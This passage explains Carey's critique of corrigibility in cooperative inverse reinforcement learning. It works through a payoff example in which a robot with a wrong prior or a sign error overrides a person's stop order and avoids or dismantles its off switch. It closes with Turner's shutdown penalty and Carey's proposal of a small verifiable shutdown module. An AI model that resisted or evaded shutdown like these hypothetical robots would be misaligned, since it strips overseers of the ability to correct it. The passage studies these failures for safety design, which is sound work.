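The robot in the example defers because it allows for the possibility of −20. If its designers leave that outcome out of its *prior*, the beliefs it starts with, it will be certain that the plan is worth +10. When the person orders it to stop, it can only conclude that the person is mistaken. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) objects that such a robot obeys its off switch only if its designers have got its beliefs right, even though an off switch is meant for when everything else has gone wrong.

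He illustrated this with a game in which a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which value the risky action has. In one case in ten, a sign error makes the robot count the −50 as a large gain. The error and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. The other 95% of cases add at most 1.9, so the average payoff is negative whatever the person does. Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty robot assigns a value of 54 to continuing and 0 to shutting down.

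If the designers hard-code obedience to the switch, the person can do well by ordering the safe action and shutting the robot down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot that knows about the code may take a route on which nobody can press the switch. The designers could reward the robot for shutting down by as much as it would expect to get from carrying on. Carey showed that this works if avoiding the switch leaves the robot worse off, but fails if the robot gains even slightly from avoiding it, for instance by using the switch's parts for something else.

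Turner and colleagues present their penalty as a partial answer because it discourages a system from avoiding shutdown and doesn't require a correct account of human preferences. It does require a suitable baseline and penalty strength, and the trial-and-error version still disabled its off switch. Carey recommended a shutdown module small and simple enough for engineers to verify separately, which would work even if the objective, the prior and the rest of the program were wrong. The rest of the system would also need a small incentive to keep the module and no incentive to damage or remove it.
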